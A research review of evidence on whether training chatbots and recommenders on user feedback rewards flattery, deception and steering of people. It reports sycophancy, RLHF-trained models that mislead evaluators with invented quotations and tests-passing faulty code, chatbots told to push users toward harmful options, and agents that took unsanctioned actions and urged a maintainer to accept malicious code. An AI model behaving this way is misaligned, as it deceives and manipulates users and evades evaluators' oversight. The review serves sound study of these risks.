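There is some evidence that testing assistants on simulators they were not trained on can be useful. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that such tests favoured the same assistant as human participants did. That assistant was trained on a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, and it also did well with models role-playing as users. Assistants trained on the role-playing models did much worse when tested on the simulator that had learned from real messages. The researchers therefore suggest testing across simulators as a practical substitute for some human studies. However, they measured helpfulness, and nobody has shown that the same test predicts whether an assistant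 would manipulate people.

A test of steering would need simulators that respond to the particular influence as people do. Huang's comparison can check this for flattery by measuring how much each simulator's pushback changes when the chatbot disagrees with it. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison on simulators, then having people complete a subset of the tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold.

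## Whether real users' feedback rewards manipulation

Researchers can avoid the problems of simulated users by studying how real people rate chatbots. Training on those ratings would produce the manipulation seen with simulated users only if people reward flattery or deception and chatbots learn to flatter or deceive as a result. To single out vulnerable people, as forecast, chatbots would also have to learn which users will reward a harmful reply. There is good evidence that people reward flattery and fair evidence that chatbots learn to flatter from their ratings, but almost none that a chatbot has learned from real ratings to target vulnerable people.

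### What people reward

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to discuss a real conflict they'd had with someone in an eight-turn chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was told to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either an approving or a critical reply.

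In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people in the live chats rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality. They also trusted it 8 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Compared with people who talked to the critical chatbot, they considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These results support claim 4, that such a policy would influence real people, at least for a chatbot instructed to flatter. They support only one part of claim 3, the assumption that people reward flattery, because nobody trained a chatbot on the ratings.

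The experiment probably overstates the reward for flattery, because the other chatbot had instructions to find fault. People preferred approval to condemnation, but they might have been just as happy with an adviser that considered both sides.

None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, such as personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed how strongly people preferred the flattering chatbot. The reward for flattery came from a broad sample of people discussing fairly low-stakes conflicts, whereas in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the reward for harmful replies came from a gullible minority. If most users reward flattery, a chatbot can gain by flattering everyone, without identifying who is susceptible.

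People show a weaker preference for agreement when they choose between ordinary replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of such choices. A language model rated how much each reply agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

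| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | Users of an open website, asking their own questions | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred the more agreeable reply | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred the less agreeable reply | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
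| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Much of this is harmless, since a good reply to a correct claim should agree with it. Worryingly, users also favoured replies that agreed with their invalid moral claims, with a gap of 23.4 points. Annotators in Community Alignment, however, slightly preferred replies that challenged such claims.

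Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's users most resemble people who press a thumbs-up button, because they ask about things that matter to them and have no obligation to judge the replies carefully. A company that trains on its own users' ratings may therefore reward flattery more than one that trains on ratings from paid annotators. The comparison is rough, however, because the two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

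### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Anthropic has ratings from the thumbs-up button on its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether harm followed. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and over 95% of its grades were within one severity level of a human's.

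Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or personal decisions was rare in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600 they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

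Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This was true whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, moral judgements or personal decisions.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, often because they had come to regret it. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. A company could therefore reduce the reward for bad advice by asking for ratings later, once users know how things turned out. This would help less with false beliefs, because a person who still holds one has no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating.

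This evidence comes from a real product, but it doesn't show that users gave the rating because of the distortion. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a message to an ex-partner may be pleased just to get one. Anthropic also points out that these users "are not being passively manipulated", since they usually ask for the verdict or the script themselves. The ratings therefore support the assumption behind claim 3 that people reward validation, but they are weaker evidence about whether people reward being steered towards something they hadn't intended. The rates are relevant to claim 5, although they don't show whether training on feedback caused the behaviour.

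### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

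A simple model shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose that a flattering reply gains t points from the thumbs signal and loses c points from the main signal, and that the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight. Flattery then raises the total reward when

w × t > (1 − w) × c.

If the main signal penalises flattery twice as heavily as the thumbs signal rewards it, training favours flattery only when w, the weight on the thumbs signal, exceeds two thirds. If some other change weakens the penalty to a quarter of the thumbs reward, any w above one fifth is enough. Training can therefore start to favour flattery even though users like it no more than before.

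OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

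OpenAI's update is the most important evidence for claim 3, because the company included real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and got a more sycophantic chatbot. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account does not compare the update with an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

### Other attempts to train on user signals

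*PRISM-X* is a cleaner comparison, in which fine-tuning the same base model on people's ratings made it slightly more sycophantic. Two reports from chatbot developers describe what happens when the feedback comes from a product's users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. The chatbot began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which were common in messages that had earned the reaction. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% after moderate training and 2.8% after more aggressive training, and only the aggressive version said it repetitively. Users had probably reacted to a pleasant conversation that was ending, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye. A policy can thus exploit an accidental correlation in real people's feedback, much as it can exploit a simulator artifact,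 and the behavior it learns need not be manipulative.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, so a model trained to predict the ratings learned to favour flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often rated only the final answer. The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward, and instead used them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

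Both reports support claim 3 for flattery and other superficial habits. They also show that developers sometimes notice the problem and limit the influence of user feedback. This matters for claim 5 because a forecast based on the assumption that companies will train directly on raw thumbs-up ratings may be wrong about some companies.

Training may also fail to reward flattery that users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which reply people would prefer and is then used to supply the reward. This one was also trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, sampled 32 replies to each and let the preference model choose. Choosing from more candidates selects more strongly for what the preference model favours, but it didn't substantially change the share of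 disempowering replies. Users seemed to like such replies, but the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

Not every sycophantic habit comes from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with another language model as its judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed them. They had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that a judge's values can make a model more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. Deployed chatbots therefore do flatter, but the experiment with the judge is a reason for caution about blaming user ratings, which are only one possible cause.

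### Convincing people of wrong answers

Flattery is easy to recognise, and people may enjoy it knowingly. A chatbot that hides its mistakes is more like the simulated booking assistant, whose users approved because they didn't know the booking had failed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes mistakes harder for people to spot. In RLHF, a reward model usually learns to predict people's judgements, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that score highly with it.

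In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students, paid them more for correct decisions, and had them judge output from before and after training without saying which was which. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it had these effects on the evaluators:

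| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

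The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

The reward for the programming task came from a very crude simulated user. Human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so during training Wen and colleagues replaced evaluators with a rule that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between people's own verdicts. Most simulations don't show whether a policy that learned to satisfy an artificial judge goes on to mislead real people, but in this experiment it did.

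*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in that study's code. (Carroll also worked on the chatbot simulations by Williams and colleagues.) During training on the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and its reward model couldn't identify one, sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn more reward.

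Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. For the programming task, they found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not retrain the programming model.

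Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the judge's information, because people with little time cannot check a long document either. That is true of much real feedback, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question, so the experiment cannot show that standard training misleads people.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people, so their critique gives no reason to doubt that the original models misled the evaluators. The experiment still supports a conditional version of claim 3, in which training teaches a model to mislead people when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. It also supports claim 4, since the evaluators came to believe false answers. It doesn't show how often real training meets the condition in claim 3. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators,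 whom a company can give the full document, from users, who rate whatever they happen to see. They doubt that much can be learned about annotators from the experiment, but accept that training on user feedback has led to such problems in real products.

### Learning whom to flatter

The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations singled out the users who rewarded harm. None of the studies of real users' ratings has found a chatbot doing this.

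Real users differ in vulnerability. About 2% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed showed moderate or severe signs of it, such as acute distress or a major life crisis. This happens to match the 2% of gameable users in the simulation, but a person in crisis does not necessarily reward harmful replies and may badly want honest ones. Disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability, but a chatbot that treated everybody identically could produce the same pattern, because people in crisis more often ask for the kind of verdict or validation that Sharma and colleagues counted.

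*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tend to continue when the chatbot endorses a user's delusion. If so, a company that rewarded long conversations might reward such endorsement. But the correlation doesn't establish that endorsement prolongs conversations, because people deeply absorbed in a delusion may both write more and draw more endorsement.

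Chatbots can become more agreeable when given information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Putting a matching profile of the fictional user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding an earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when the conversation came from a different fictional user. These results therefore do not necessarily mean that the models had identified someone who would reward agreement. The experiment did not examine whether training on user feedback had caused the increase.

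A direct test would be to train two copies of a chatbot, one with real users' ratings and one without, and give both the same messages with different user histories attached. If the copy trained with ratings treated vulnerable users and others more differently than the second copy did, the ratings would have taught it to target vulnerable users. Outside researchers would struggle to run this test, since few have access to a company's ratings and the rated conversations.

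### What the GPT-4o case confirmed

Williams and colleagues published their simulations in 2024, a few months before the GPT-4o update, but the update gives little reason to prefer the simulations to the older and simpler expectation that human feedback encourages sycophancy. Researchers had already argued that it does, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anyone who knew that people like agreement could have predicted that adding thumbs-up ratings to the reward would make the model more agreeable. The update does count against the view that such ratings are harmless.

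The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have validated the simulations only if it had confirmed something that they alone predicted. One candidate is the prediction that the harmful behaviour would be confined to a small group of users, but the updated model was sycophantic enough in general use for OpenAI to notice within days. Another is the prediction that sycophancy benchmarks would miss the problem. OpenAI wasn't running any as part of its release process, so its reassuring offline results do not test that prediction.

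OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. This counts against the most pessimistic version of claim 5, in which companies leave manipulative systems running because users like them, since in this case OpenAI withdrew a version that its trial users had preferred.

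The quick withdrawal is less reassuring about behaviour that is harder to see. OpenAI caught even obvious flattery only after release, when a very large number of people were using the model. If a chatbot flattered only 2% of its users, most people, including most testers, would never see it do so. If that flattery raised the share of thumbs-up ratings among those users by 10 percentage points, the overall share would rise by 0.2 points, and a trial that measured approval would record a slight improvement.

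## Whether the predicted influence appeared in the world

Training on real feedback could reward steering people and still produce systems that hardly change them. Claim 4 is that systems trained this way would move real people, and claim 5 is that deployed systems do this often enough to cause harm. Researchers have gathered evidence on both claims from social media feeds and from experiments in which people talk to chatbots. The feed studies deal with real products but seldom reveal why the algorithm chose what it showed. The chatbot experiments have measured large effects on people, but mostly with chatbots that the researchers had told to produce those effects.

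### The 2021 argument over evidence

In April 2021 a member of an online forum asked for evidence of Russell's claim that recommenders change people's preferences to make them more predictable (*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff, 2021). The poster accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that existing systems were doing it. The replies offered a video about YouTube, a paper on Facebook's notifications and stories about people transformed by partisan news channels, but no experiment that had measured a change in preferences.

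One commenter had a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows them more of it, and they may become more extreme as a result. The change in the user is then a side effect, whereas in Russell's account it is part of the reason the algorithm gets so many clicks. Both explanations predict extreme feeds and can predict more extreme users, so observing either would not show which explanation is right.

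The same commenter suggested asking whether training would select the same recommender if extreme content did not make people more predictable. If it would, Russell's mechanism isn't needed to explain the feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by much the same comparison, which requires control over training. The commenter also proposed a test that would not require retraining. The recommender would choose between an item people are likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but polarises the people who click. A recommender that consistently chose the second would be giving up clicks now, presumably for more later. Outsiders would struggle to run even this test, because they would need to know how a platform's algorithm weighs the two items.

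Without such tests, the case for worry rested on reasoning alone, which is weak evidence about products with billions of very different users. Polarisation might be rising for reasons unrelated to feeds. A company's incentive to keep people on its platform is a good reason to investigate, but it is little help in predicting what an investigation would find, and even mediocre data should count for more. People who found the mechanism plausible could reply that they were entitled to believe in it until data contradicted it. Several groups have since collected data.

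### Why bots and people end up in different places

In several audits of YouTube, bots that clicked on whatever the site recommended reached increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But studies of real people's browsing found that they mostly reached extreme videos by means other than recommendations, such as links on other websites, and did not watch more of them as a session went on.

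Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to explain how both findings could be true. Their simulated service has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right, and the two extreme topics appeal to few users. The recommender suggests what similar users have consumed. Its score for user i and item j is

ŝᵢⱼ = Σₖ cos(sᵢ, sₖ) sₖⱼ / Σₖ cos(sᵢ, sₖ),

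where sᵢ is user i's record of past items, sₖⱼ is 1 if user k has consumed item j and 0 if not, and cos measures how similar two records are. The sums run over the ten users most similar to user i, so an item scores highly if most of these neighbours have consumed it.

When the simulated users chose at random from 20 recommendations, as an auditing bot might, extreme items became more common. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from roughly 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, the recommender rarely showed extreme items to those who started in the centre. On average, these users consumed fewer extreme items than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. A bot that chooses at random can therefore make a series of choices that few people would make.

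Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, and the model shows how the audits and the browsing records could both be accurate. It can't be evidence against Russell's claim, though, because the simulated users' tastes never change.

The audits also lacked a comparison with what the same person would have watched anyway. If 30% of the videos a bot reaches are partisan, but the person it stands in for would have chosen 40%, the recommender has reduced partisan viewing. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos. One bot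 then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar.

The rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers. The bots' viewing did not become more extreme relative to the person's over time. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the videos of a moderate viewer. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from their sidebars after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

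This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not steering heavy partisan viewers toward more extreme videos in early 2023, when the bots ran. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the spread of harmful misinformation, so earlier critics may have been right about the earlier system. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

A larger problem for testing claim 4 is that a bot has no opinions to change. The experiment measures what YouTube offers and uses people's own viewing to represent their independent preferences, even though they had been using YouTube all along. If its recommendations had made someone more partisan in 2018, the experiment would show a partisan viewer and a comparatively moderate recommender, and the difference would look like a result of the viewer's taste.

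### Whether slanted recommendations change minds

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments on 8,883 people, using more than 130,000 manipulated recommendations. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. A "slanted" recommender offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a "balanced" recommender offered two from each side.

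Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But nearly all the effects on attitudes, measured on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates whose opening video was conservative moved 0.05 to the right. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the difference had no detectable effect on their views.

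These participants could be persuaded. When the recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The experiment could therefore detect small changes of opinion.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for claims about algorithms and polarisation has shifted. How much their results should change someone's mind depends on what that person forecast. The first three experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. If a forecast implies that 23 minutes of slanted recommendations, the average viewing time, will move people that far, a null result has a 20% chance if the forecast is true and about a 95% chance if there is no effect. One null result therefore cuts the odds on the forecast to about a fifth of what they were. If the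 forecast is that feeds change people slowly over several years, a null result after 23 minutes is about equally likely whether the forecast is true or false, so the odds hardly change.

A small, susceptible group can also be influenced without a detectable change in the average. If 2% of participants moved by half the length of the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is too little for these experiments to detect. Williams and colleagues' chatbot still learned to do harm when the same share of its users, 2%, were gameable. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they say they cannot rule out a small vulnerable population.

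Their recommender also did not learn, because the researchers fixed its slant in advance. They therefore tested whether one-sided recommendations influence people, but not whether an algorithm trained on engagement would discover recommendations that do. A trained system might find the one video in fifty that influences a particular viewer.

A trial built to find politically important effects could easily miss a smaller one that is commercially useful, since a recommender that serves the same users for a long time can profit from very small shifts. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against widespread harm than against the existence of an incentive to influence users.

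### Live feeds on Twitter and X

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied what a real platform promoted. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about every post without knowing which set it came from.

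The algorithm selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological set, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Its selections also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other side. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological set. Earlier trials inside Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was raising engagement partly with political material that people said they didn't want.

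This supports the general worry about rewarding engagement, but it fits the commenter's simpler explanation at least as well as Russell's. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or spending two minutes on it. An algorithm like this will promote angry posts if people respond to them straight away, whether or not the posts change anyone. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each post, so they don't know whether the worse feelings about opponents lasted.

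Stronger evidence that a live feed can change opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when Twitter had become X, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Some participants therefore had to switch feeds and others stayed where they were:

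| | Previously on the chronological feed, switched to the algorithm | Previously on the algorithm, switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No detectable change |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No detectable change | No detectable change |

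For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The contrast between the two columns may help explain an earlier finding. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes, which many people found reassuring. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching an algorithm off may come too late. X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them and seeing their posts after it was switched off. This explanation is plausible, but the groups may also have differed in other ways. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one, so the people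 whose opinions moved were an unusual minority.

The trial may have found no effect on partisanship partly because it was short. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. In a separate experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party.

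The X experiment supports claim 4 for a deployed recommender, but it does not test Russell's mechanism. Users became more conservative without becoming more partisan or more hostile to the other party, and the results do not show that the new opinions made them click more. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts were popular.

In the simulations, steering a user increases the system's reward only if the change in the user lasts. Follows on X match the simulations in this one respect, because they last until the user undoes them, and introductions to new accounts seem to have been one way opinions changed there. An algorithm could therefore be rewarded for the clicks an introduction brings while also changing the user's opinions.

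None of these studies establishes whether the recommender was planning ahead. If it ranked posts by immediate engagement, a null result does not show that a planning system would be harmless, and a change in users' opinions is not evidence that planning caused it. Short comparisons between feeds also miss effects on the people who write the posts. If writers have learned that angry posts do well under the algorithm, the chronological feed will contain them too, and the difference between the feeds will understate the algorithm's influence.

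Forecasts based on recommenders' incentives have a mixed record. There is little support for the bold forecast that rewarding clicks makes users in general more extreme. YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than what its most partisan viewers chose for themselves, and X changed opinions without detectably increasing polarisation. A more cautious forecast has done well, namely that ranking for engagement will promote things people say they don't want and will sometimes change their opinions. An incentive diagram would look much the same for YouTube and X, so it could not have predicted their different results.

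### Chatbots that researchers told to persuade

Experiments with chatbots have found much larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and university researchers compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

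| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a follow-up, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They then moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

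The AI lost its whole lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up, so if a company rewarded a chatbot for changing minds, users' reactions would do little to discourage false claims.

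In a fourth study, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that worked against the user. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decision with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or one with both that goal and a list of psychological tactics.

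In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the simpler manipulative assistant's rate was either 27 or 33 percentage points higher than the neutral one's, because the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. Adding the tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. More than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful, although 29% of those who faced the tactics in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

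Nobody in this experiment risked losing money or a friend, and people may follow advice more casually when nothing is at stake. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health might have made them vulnerable to distress, so the results could understate the danger to the people a manipulative chatbot could hurt most.

### From following instructions to learning from reward

Both experiments support claim 4, because they show that conversation with a current model can change what people believe, give and choose. They don't directly support claim 3, because the researchers wrote the goal into the prompt. A system that learns to steer people has no such instruction and has to learn during training that influencing them increases its reward.

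The experiments do make one part of that process look easier. Sabour and colleagues' assistant needed only a goal, since the model could already pursue it. If training on feedback gave a chatbot a similar goal, the training would not also have to teach it the psychology needed to pursue that goal.

Training on ratings might make a chatbot more persuasive even if persuading people doesn't improve its ratings. Participants rated Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI above the brief, slow version for the strength of its arguments, how much they had learned and how enjoyable it was. If training on ratings makes replies longer and more specific, as it did in *PRISM-X*, and such replies also change minds, a company could make its chatbot more persuasive while trying to make it more informative. Users would still be persuaded, but this would be a side effect rather than steering, since the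 chatbot would get the same ratings if nobody changed their mind.

A similar argument applies to companionship. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for AISI (Gausen, 2025), reported that people in long-running studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and that a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot created the strongest attachment. Gausen suggests that training on short-term preferences may be partly responsible. Together with the rise in relationship-seeking in *PRISM-X*, these findings provide some evidence for each step from ratings to attachment. But the evidence comes from different studies, and nobody has followed a single chatbot from its training data to its effects on users over several months.

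AISI has also seen influence that nobody requested. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI's later review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), describes a model that tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code as a means of completing a technical task. This makes it harder to argue that models influence people only when instructed. It is weaker evidence about user feedback, because the maintainer was not a user and was not rating the model, and because AISI had disabled some safety filters for the test.

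### Whether laboratory effects carry over

AISI's review, published in December 2026, draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It lists recent reports of people using AI to influence others, including state-linked groups that built false identities to get jobs at Western companies and extremists who used AI to expand recruitment. AISI notes that we can't tell from such examples how effective the influence was. The people in these cases also chose the goal themselves and used AI to pursue it, so the cases provide little evidence about what a company's chatbot might learn from its users.

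Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory findings but argues that real influence may be harder to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons to agree. Their participants were paid for a conversation of about 15 minutes, whereas most people ignore most political messages. Outside the laboratory, messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a very persuasive chatbot will have little effect if few people talk to it. People also get much of their advice from friends and doctors they trust, whereas the human persuaders in the experiments were strangers.

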